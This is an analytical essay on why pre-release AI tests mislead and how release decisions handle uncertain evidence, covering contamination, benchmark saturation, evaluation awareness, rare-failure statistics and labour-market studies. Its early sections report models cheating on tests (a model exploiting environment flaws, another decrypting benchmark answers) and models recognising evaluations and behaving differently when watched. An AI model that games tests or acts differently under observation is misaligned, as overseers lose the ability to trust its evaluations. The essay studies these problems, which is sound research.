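Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, usually makes it look more capable. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had accidentally mixed parts of several standard benchmarks into the training set. Gipiškis and colleagues note that translation makes such leaks harder to detect, because a search for the English questions will not find a Korean version, for example. Some benchmark creators put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data.

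A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers during the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, but people have since published some of those answers in academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) describes cases in which the model came across these published answers, and others in which it recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Removing benchmark questions from the training data would not have prevented either kind of case.

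METR had a related difficulty when it tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks. The model often exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out, and METR detected this kind of cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those runs, because counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them all as failures may miss tasks it could have completed without cheating. METR adds that the cheating rate itself can depend partly on the prompts in the test setup.

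A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, appears to have reached this point. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes how a programmer reached 94% on version 2.1 in August 2026 with a homemade setup, then noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. One person's blog is weak evidence, but the statistical problem applies to any benchmark. With 100 tasks, a score of 94% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so hardly any of the remaining range can show a real improvement. This matters for safety testing because a developer can use a low score on a test of hacking skill to argue that a model is not yet dangerous, but a near-perfect score cannot support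 that argument or show how far the model's skill extends beyond the test.

### Tests that differ from use

Even a fresh, difficult test with good coverage can mislead if its conditions are unlike those of real use. The Epic model had this problem when hospitals with sicker patients adopted it. For language models, the best recent measurement of the problem is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen tested whether agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, made safe decisions when faced with a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They then looked for comparable decisions in real use.

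All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. People had feared the opposite, that models would behave well under observation and badly elsewhere. A developer relying on such tests would overestimate how dangerous its agents are. This is less alarming than underestimating the danger, but it could still lead the developer to hold back a useful product or train a model to fix a fault that appears only in tests.

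The largest gaps occurred in models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. In a follow-up experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

### Evaluation awareness

All 12 models that Li and colleagues examined could tell tests from real use, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, given one test transcript and one real one, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. In June 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to near the American level within a few months.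 According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the finding came from the lab Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Recognising a test when asked is different from recognising one unprompted. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, counts how often models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo's co-founder, described a rapid increase. The news site Forkast has reported Apollo's results for two OpenAI models. Anthropic also looks at its models' internal activity. It publishes a system card for each model, which reports on the model's tests and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collected the rates from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card.

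| Model | Rate | What the rate counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20%, rising to 80% during training | Awareness that the model put into words | Li and colleagues, from Anthropic's system card |
| Experimental models at Apollo Research | 20.6%, against 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Awareness in Apollo's tests | Hobbhahn |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16%, against 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Samples in which the model put into words that it was in an alignment test | Forkast |
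| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43%, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 | Audit transcripts in which internal readings linked awareness to a choice the model made | cheema |

These rows are not comparable, because the two figures of 43% count different things and even the same model can produce very different rates. Hobbhahn reports a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Li and colleagues cite an Apollo study in which it reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to tempt it into scheming. Rates of stated awareness are also minimums, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The fall from 43% to 16% between the OpenAI models could mean that the newer one recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less.

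Results conflict on whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, which is what matters for a release decision. According to Hobbhahn, models do more covert harm when researchers suppress their awareness of being evaluated and less when researchers induce it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on one test environment, which peralice calls very tentative. After peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, the fact of an evaluation alone made no significant difference.

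These findings can all be true, because the models and tasks were different, but they give an assessor no general correction to apply. The correction depends on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as on how often the model recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, recognises 43% of the runs as tests, and never misbehaves in those. Its failure rate in the other 57% is then 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75%, which is higher than the test showed, but not drastically. If the same model recognised 95% of the runs, the rate in the rest would be 20%. If recognition made no difference to its behaviour, the original 1% would be right however often it recognised a test. This is why cheema complains that Anthropic publishes how often its models are aware of tests but gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes their behaviour.

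### Rare failures

Even if none of these problems applies, a test that finds no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the probability that *n* independent tests all find no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. When *n* is large, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

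After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could then have up to 30,000 failures a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would occur about 100 times a day in such a service, but 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of showing it.

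The formula requires the tests to come from the same mix of conversations as real use. If they leave out 1% of that mix, the results put no limit on the failure rate within the missing part, and in the worst case the model fails there every time. The ceiling on the overall failure rate then rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, which is more than a million failures a day. Running another million tests of the same kind would hardly lower that ceiling, because they would all miss the same 1%.

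The independence of the tests matters just as much. Developers often make a large test set by rewording a small number of scenarios. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios in 100 versions each, and a model always handles every version of a scenario the same way, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the ceiling is 3%. The formula also assumes that the scoring is right. If a grader misses half of all failures, the ceiling doubles.

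Evaluation awareness also reduces the number of useful tests. If a model recognises 43% of the 10,000 tests and behaves well in those because it recognises them, only 5,700 provide evidence about how it behaves in use. That raises the ceiling to 0.053% if recognition is random, but it probably isn't. Scenarios that offer an unusual temptation may be both the most informative and the easiest to recognise, in which case the remaining 5,700 would mostly be routine conversations.

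Taking tests from real use can make them more representative. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in 2026, proposes starting from anonymised conversations with a recent model to see how a new one would behave. This should improve coverage and make the tests look less artificial, but it cannot include uses that people will first try because the new model is better. The replayed conversations also may not look entirely natural to the new model. Li and colleagues removed the ends of real conversations and had other models rewrite them. Even with nine messages replaced, traces of the model that wrote the rest still affected whether a reader took the conversation for a test.

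### The measurement trap

Tests also get worse with use. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be assessed, they work towards the measure and neglect its purpose. Schools teach to the test, and programmers judged by lines of code write long programs. Gasser and colleagues call this the measurement trap. They think it is worse in AI because test results feed directly into training, so no person has to understand the test and work out how to do well on it.

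Gasser and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The company had adapted its cars to pass the test without serving its purpose. An AI developer could do the same deliberately, but Gasser and colleagues argue that a model can also learn to perform for the test without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever raises the score.

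The Volkswagen comparison describes the outcome well but is a poor guide to blame. A regulator could look for the Volkswagen engineers' decision in documents and code. If a model's behaviour in tests emerged from training, there may be no decision to find, and the developer may not have expected the behaviour either. Hsu and Arnesen's results complicate the comparison further because their agents performed worse under test, whereas a carmaker cheats to make its cars perform better.

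Gasser and colleagues also overstate how directly the trap works when they write that models adapt during an evaluation. A model may respond to signs that it is being tested, but its weights normally stay fixed during the test. The lasting adaptation happens afterwards, when a developer trains on similar tasks or picks the version that scored best. A test that the developer never sees should therefore stay informative longer than a public leaderboard. It will probably still become somewhat less informative, because developers learn from each release which kinds of results cause them trouble.

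One proposal is to treat a test's decay as information. If scores suddenly approach the maximum, the leading models all begin to score nearly the same, or benchmark scores rise while performance in use does not, the test has probably stopped measuring what it used to. Replacing it with a harder one is necessary but doesn't explain what went wrong. The proposal uses the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, as an example of learning from a bad instrument. The mirror had passed its checks because the instruments used to check it were wrongly calibrated. The error was consistent, so engineers could work out its cause and correct for it. The error in an AI test is harder to correct because it changes with each new model.

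### What imperfect tests still catch

Testing before release is still useful despite these faults, most of which weaken a reassuring result much more than a worrying one. If testers get a model to find a serious vulnerability in real software, and confirm that it did not get the answer from an existing source, they know it has the capability, even if their prompts were clumsy or they tried only a few scenarios. Barnett and Thiergart, who doubt that testing can ever show a system to be safe, agree that a demonstrated capability is conclusive and that safeguards must at least be strong enough to deal with it.

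Tests can also reveal behaviour that users would want to know about. METR could not clearly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at software tasks, but it found before the general release that the model cheated unusually often. A firm that plans to give the model unsupervised work can act on this finding, for example by checking how the model obtained its results as well as whether they look right.

An inconclusive test can change how a developer releases a model. In 2025, for example, several developers added extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models might help with biological weapons. These tests had the usual weaknesses, and better ones might have shown that the safeguards were unnecessary. But without any tests, the developers would have had no particular reason to treat these models differently from earlier ones.

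## Estimating what release will do to people and the economy

Even if an assessor had fixed every fault in the algebra tutor's tests and knew exactly how often the tutor gets an equation wrong and how often it flatters, they still could not say how pupils would do in the exam. That depends on the pupils, their teachers and the school, who all change what they do once pupils start using the tutor.

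Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, sort the effects of AI by order. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as an accurate answer or a toxic one. Second-order effects are longer-term results of people using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes that come from AI's role in society. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, which are the system's capability and behaviour. To learn whether AI assistants improve people's work, or how they will change employment, Schwartz and colleagues turn to programme evaluation, which social scientists use to study job-training schemes and new curricula.

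The scheme correctly places much of what matters outside the system, though its orders are less neat than they sound. A pupil who believes a wrong answer is harmed within a minute, and that harm is neither an output nor a long-term consequence. People also adapt to the system. A pupil who finds the tutor reliable stops checking its working, and a teacher who knows that the whole class has it may stop setting homework. Use spreads to pupils and purposes that the pilot never covered. The product also affects people who never use it. A pupil without the tutor can lose a grade if the exam board marks on a curve and everyone else has improved. Some harms take years to appear. A law firm that gives its junior lawyers' work to AI may not notice a problem until a decade later, when it needs experienced lawyers and has trained none.

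Berman and Cooper (2024) argue in *On the limits of evaluation* that many of the problems that evaluations of societal impact are meant to solve are problems of governance. This seems right for a question such as whether a gain for keen pupils justifies a loss for struggling ones, which no measurement can answer. But whether the struggling pupils lose anything is a factual question, and somebody still has to estimate the answer.

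### One user's gain and everyone's gain

The usual way to estimate an effect is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the product. Let *u(p)* be the average outcome for users when a share *p* of the population uses the product, and *v(p)* the average outcome for everyone else. A trial estimates *u(p)* − *v(p)*, the effect on one user at that level of adoption. The total effect is *u*(1) − *v*(0), the difference between everyone using the product and nobody using it.

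The effect measured in a trial can be very different from the total effect of release. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. A developer gives 100 of them an AI assistant that improves their applications, and 15 of them get jobs, a success rate of 15%. The other 900 applicants compete for the remaining 85 jobs, and their success rate falls to 9.4%. The trial would show a gain of 5.6 percentage points. But if all 1,000 applicants use the assistant, there are still only 100 jobs, so each applicant again has a 10% chance and the total effect is zero.

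The trial's figure of 5.6 points is slightly too high even for its own 100 users. They gained 5 points compared with a world without the assistant, and the other 0.6 is what the remaining applicants lost. Repeating the trial with more people would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

The example also shows why people would keep using such a product. In the trial, a user's chance of getting a job is about 1.6 times a non-user's. If that ratio holds as the assistant spreads, the last person without it has a 6.3% chance of a job while everybody else has 10%, so that person would gain 3.7 percentage points by starting to use it. Every user can then truthfully report that the assistant helps, and the developer can cite near-universal adoption, although the applicants as a group have gained nothing and may be paying for a subscription.

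The estimate of zero total effect on employment assumes a fixed number of jobs. If the assistant helped employers fill posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, the total effect would be positive. If it made all applications look equally polished, employers might choose worse candidates, and neither the trial nor an audit of the employer's own hiring software would be likely to show this. Trials can also understate effects. When ten pupils in a class use the algebra tutor and the teacher spends the time saved on the other twenty, all thirty may improve, and comparing the two groups will miss part of the benefit.

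A trial's result equals the total effect only if one person's use does not affect anyone else's outcome, an assumption statisticians call "no interference". The assumption is reasonable for a tool that helps somebody read small print, but not for anything that people use to compete.

### Programming, from the single task to the finished product

Programming best shows how much the answer depends on the level measured, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. The 19% slowdown that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from a METR trial, which *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly assigned each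 task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

In a small trial of unusually experienced developers using AI tools from early 2025, the developers forecast before starting that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%, even though the researchers had given them details of the study's design. A trial this small and specific is weak evidence about what AI does for programmers now, but it is much better evidence about forecasts, because all three groups got the direction of the effect wrong.

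METR ran a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helps most.

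The trial broke down because use of the product had spread. Assessors normally get more evidence by waiting until after release, but here waiting meant they could no longer make a comparison with people working without AI. Researchers who want that comparison may have to collect the data early.

Surveys are easier to run than measurements but not a very good substitute for them. In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

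At the level of the firm, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted). Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

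To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, gave an increase of 1.46 times at the level of use reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two methods designed for cases where people adopt at different times gave an average increase at adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

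The 1.46 is close to an individual effect because the method removes anything that affected all developers in the same month. Some of those shared changes also came from AI. Automated code review, for example, reached everyone at about the time of the order, whether or not they wrote code with AI. The 2.09 includes all the shared changes, even those unrelated to AI. AI's total effect at the company may therefore lie between the two figures, but we can't determine where from the data.

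Neither number includes the added work for reviewers. The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Developers later reversed changes at about the same rate as before, which is somewhat reassuring. But that rate would not reveal code that works today but that nobody at the company understands when it fails in three years.

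Developers can submit more pull requests without producing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each adopter of AI coding tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, partly because many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tools up to autonomous agents, commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, which are packaged versions for users, rose by 30%.

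Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by weak links. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and launch it, and writing code faster does little to speed up those steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one is a poor substitute for the other. For a single stage where code *X* and human review *H* have equal weight, that elasticity gives an output of *Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, unless the reviewers also get faster. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how scores on a test of coding skill could keep improving for years while the effect on finished software barely changed.

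Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that firms build for their own use and measure quality only indirectly, so they do not prove that the additional code was worthless.

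| What the researchers measured | Change with AI | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own estimate of time per task | 20% less | Becker and colleagues |
| Measured time per task | 19% more | Becker and colleagues |
| One developer's pull requests after adoption | 1.46 times | He and colleagues |
| Pull requests per developer across the firm | 2.09 times | He and colleagues |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Demirer and colleagues |
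| Commits | 2.8 times | Demirer and colleagues |
| Releases | 1.3 times | Demirer and colleagues |
| Total use of new apps in their first three months | No increase | Demirer and colleagues |

The tools, dates and people differ between studies, so some of the variation in the table is not due to level. These differences can't explain the fall from 17.3 to 1.3, because those figures come from one study with one design. A developer could choose almost any number in that range and honestly describe it as the effect of AI on programmers' output.

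### The missing jobs

The effect on employment is even harder to estimate, because nobody can assign half of an economy to work without AI. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers believe that firms are failing to hire these workers rather than dismissing them. They suspect AI, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

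The number of missing jobs is the gap between projected and actual employment, so it depends heavily on the projection. The November report projected employment from its 2005–2019 trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when office employment grew by 1.9% a year, and found twice as many missing jobs. The two calculations may not cover exactly the same industries, but the growth rate alone can make a large difference. Thirty million jobs growing at 1.5% a year become 33.3 million after seven years. At 1.9% they become 34.2 million, which adds about 900,000 missing jobs.

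The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts the peak of white-collar employment in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Firms had almost no time to reorganise around it before the decline began. But these industries have kept increasing their output with fewer people, as one would expect if AI or something else were making their workers more productive.

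Denmark has much better records, and the evidence there at first suggested the opposite. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys about chatbots to official data on pay and hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), gives the sample as 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Most employers in these occupations had started to use chatbots, and workers reported benefits. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out any larger than 2%. The work itself had changed, however, with new tasks such as overseeing AI.

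A later study from the Danish central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), does find an effect. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Relative to non-adopters, these firms had fallen 6% behind trend after two years and 11% behind by late 2025. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Total Danish employment had barely changed, because the shrinking firms employ too few people to affect the total.

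Both Danish studies can be right. Humlum and Vestergaard's data ended about a year earlier, and a slowdown in hiring takes time to show. A survey of people in work is also likely to miss those whom firms never hired, though the workplace figures should have captured some of this effect. An official who had read only the earlier study in 2025 might reasonably have concluded that AI was not affecting employment, which would have been a correct reading of the evidence but a bad forecast for small firms.

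American studies of young workers mostly find harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers' employment in those occupations held steady. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates in the most exposed subjects were initially 5 percentage points less likely to be employed and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into worse-paid sectors.

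*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had decreased it. This is good evidence against mass dismissals at the time. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because a manager who never advertises a post may not think of that as a change, and because the survey counts firms rather than workers.

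Using spending records for more than 21,000 American firms from the business-payments company Ramp, Kharazian (2026) found in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* that AI adopters increased their headcount by about 10% over two years. The increase came entirely from the heaviest spenders, and adopters were already growing faster than other firms. Even if AI did cause the extra growth, the title's claim would not follow, because adopters may have grown by taking customers from rivals, which may then have cut jobs. A study of adopters alone cannot show whether the economy as a whole has more jobs or fewer.

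Researchers do not even agree on whether AI, where it harms workers, reduces employment or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell while pay hardly changed, and Bonin and colleagues found no effect on wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, instead found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment.

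More data will narrow some of these differences but will not remove the main difficulty. Each of these studies rests on a guess about what would have happened without AI, and every available comparison is imperfect. Projecting an old trend forward leaves out the effects of the pandemic. Firms that avoid AI differ from firms that adopt it, and may lose business to them. Less exposed occupations, such as nursing and plumbing, did not have the same hiring boom and correction as software. If a government won't act without undisputed proof that AI is eliminating jobs, it may never act, and companies will be able to cite the lack of proof for a long time.

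### What an assessor can estimate beforehand

The effects of a release are this uncertain even in hindsight, so it would be unreasonable to demand a precise forecast beforehand. But assessors have several methods, and each can help answer part of the question if they are clear about its assumptions.

Task-based measures are the closest to ordinary testing. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, gives models tasks from a range of professions and has experienced professionals compare the results with human work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 2025 models matched or outperformed up to 47% of industry professionals on it. This is far more informative about jobs than a score on school algebra. But using it to predict employment requires assuming that a job is the sum of such tasks, that somebody will specify each task as clearly as the benchmark does, and that checking the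 result costs little. Later benchmarks with longer and messier tasks would relax only the second assumption.

Programming shows some of the risk in predicting economic effects from task scores. Between 2023 and 2024, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI went from solving 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a widely used software benchmark, to solving 71.7%. A few months later, experts predicted that AI would save the developers in METR's study a lot of time, and they were wrong. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that such forecasts may be wrong even when the tools are excellent, because the benefit shrinks before it reaches the user. A task score can show where to look for an effect but not how large it will be, though a very low score is a fair reason to expect little for now.

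Exposure indices cover the whole economy. Researchers take descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, ask experts or a model which ones AI could perform or speed up, and combine the answers into a score. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) notes that the International Labour Organization's 2025 index put one worker in four worldwide in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The ILO concluded that most of these jobs were more likely to change than to disappear. The index is based on the assumption that what AI could do is a guide to what employers will use it for. It does not show whether an exposed worker will become more valuable or redundant.

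These indices have been partly checked. The falls in young people's employment occurred in exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found them mainly where AI automates the work rather than assisting the worker, so a score that separates those uses predicts more than a general one. But Bonin and colleagues found that firms' adoption of AI accounted for only about a quarter of the jobs lost in Denmark's exposed industries. The rest may still include some effects of AI, for example on firms that lost customers to adopters. Edlich and Slok replace theoretical exposure with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. This should be more accurate, but such records exist only after release and describe the users of one product.

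In a field trial, people use the system in something like real conditions. Schwartz and colleagues propose randomized trials with hundreds or thousands of participants over days or weeks, in which observers record what people do as a result of the system's answers. Such a trial could reveal that pupils stop checking the tutor's working, which no benchmark would. Using it to predict the effects of release means assuming that a few weeks resemble a few years and that the participants do not affect one another or anyone else. Schwartz and colleagues concede that even results from thousands of people do not automatically support conclusions about the workforce or democracy.

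Better trial design can deal with some of these problems. A researcher could give the job assistant to nobody in some towns, a tenth of applicants in others and everybody in the rest, instead of giving it to 100 applicants in one town. Comparing the towns where everybody has it with those where nobody does would correctly show an effect of zero, provided that applicants don't compete across town boundaries. But each town counts roughly as one observation, so the trial needs many towns. METR faces a similar trade-off. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to AI or no AI would stop developers from holding back tasks, but it would leave fewer independent comparisons and might drive away even more of AI's keenest users.

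Simulations can cover a product's spread through an entire economy because the modeller fills gaps in the data with assumptions. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. The range runs from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. The model takes both factors as inputs, although they are what an assessor most needs to know. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports on scenarios Anthropic has published for the US job market under three levels of disruption. Such scenarios are useful for planning, since a government can test whether its unemployment insurance would survive each one. Their accuracy as forecasts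 cannot be checked until the years they describe have passed.

Economists can at least test their economic models on the past. A model started in 2022 with only the information available then should reproduce the fall in American office jobs and the small change in total Danish employment. Failing this test would be informative, but passing would prove little, because economists who know the outcome can adjust a model until it fits.

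Staged release is the only one of these methods that lets the developer observe the real product in real use, and the developer can also stop the release partway. Its early results are a reliable forecast only if the people in an early stage resemble those who come later. They did not at the company that He and colleagues studied, where developers took up AI at different times. The early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before adopting it, and heavy users later roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing. A first stage made up of volunteers would have accurately forecast the effect on volunteers but not on everyone else. Choosing at random who goes first would solve this.

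A small release stage can also miss effects that depend on scale, even if its users are chosen at random. If 5% of the company's developers had doubled their output, the reviewers would have had 5% more to read and might not have noticed. The overload came when nearly everyone used AI. The job assistant also looks best when few people have it. An AI developer that widens access a few users at a time, across the whole country, may therefore see good results at every earlier stage and still misjudge the effects of full release.

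Releasing the product to entire communities in a random order avoids much of this problem. An education authority could give the algebra tutor to every pupil in some randomly chosen districts a year before the others, then compare exam results. It would have to wait for the exams, and years longer to see any effect on pupils' careers. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to release this way because anyone with an internet connection can usually sign up, and after a worldwide launch no district is left without it for comparison.

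## How an uncertain result becomes a decision to release

Even good estimates of a system's effects rarely settle whether to release it. The person who decides usually has a result that neither shows serious harm nor rules it out, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof and what they must show.

### Two rules for one result

A permissive rule allows a developer to release a system unless someone has shown that it does serious harm, while a strict rule allows release only if someone has ruled serious harm out.

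Suppose testers want to know whether a new model would help novices plan how to make a dangerous pathogen. Ten volunteers work with the model and ten with only a search engine. An expert judges three of the plans made with the model workable, and two of the plans made without it. The difference is ten percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could lie roughly anywhere between a fall of 28 points and a rise of 48. Two developers could agree on all of this evidence and still make different decisions. One that follows the permissive rule would release the model, because nobody has shown that it helps novices. The strict rule requires evidence that the model doesn't help, so a developer that follows it would hold the model back.

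The permissive rule can let a harmful system reach the public, and many of the people it harms never agreed to the risk. The strict rule can block a system that would have helped people, such as a tutor for pupils who have no other. That loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the pupils who would have passed an exam with the tutor's help.

The choice of rule also affects how much a developer tests. With five volunteers in each group, the result would be even less conclusive, which would make release easier under the permissive rule and harder under the strict one. A developer therefore has a reason to test as little as it can under the permissive rule and to test a lot under the strict one, though the strict rule also gives it a reason to pick tests it expects its model to pass.

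No developer could literally satisfy a strict rule that a model be proven safe before release. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's capability. Even after 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about three in 10,000. Somebody therefore has to choose a standard of proof for the rule, such as a chance of harm below 1%.

Developers have tried to make the strict rule workable by testing for precursors, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes it can safely continue until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous skill may follow the precursor too quickly for the next test to catch it, or that both may appear at once. A breakthrough in training or elicitation could have the same result. They conclude that tests can show the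 latest point at which a developer must act, but not that it is safe to wait until then.

The developers that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that their models would help someone make biological weapons. They followed a version of the strict rule, releasing a model *without safeguards* only if tests had ruled out the danger. Adding needless safeguards does much less harm than withholding a model. If the models were in fact harmless, the developers paid for unnecessary filters and some biologists could not get answers to legitimate questions, but everyone else could still use the product.

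Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave stronger reasons for such safeguards. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that the company has seen concerning results in biological uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, and has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending his company's record, but if he is right, the evidence for strong biological safeguards now includes more than inconclusive tests.

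### A worked decision

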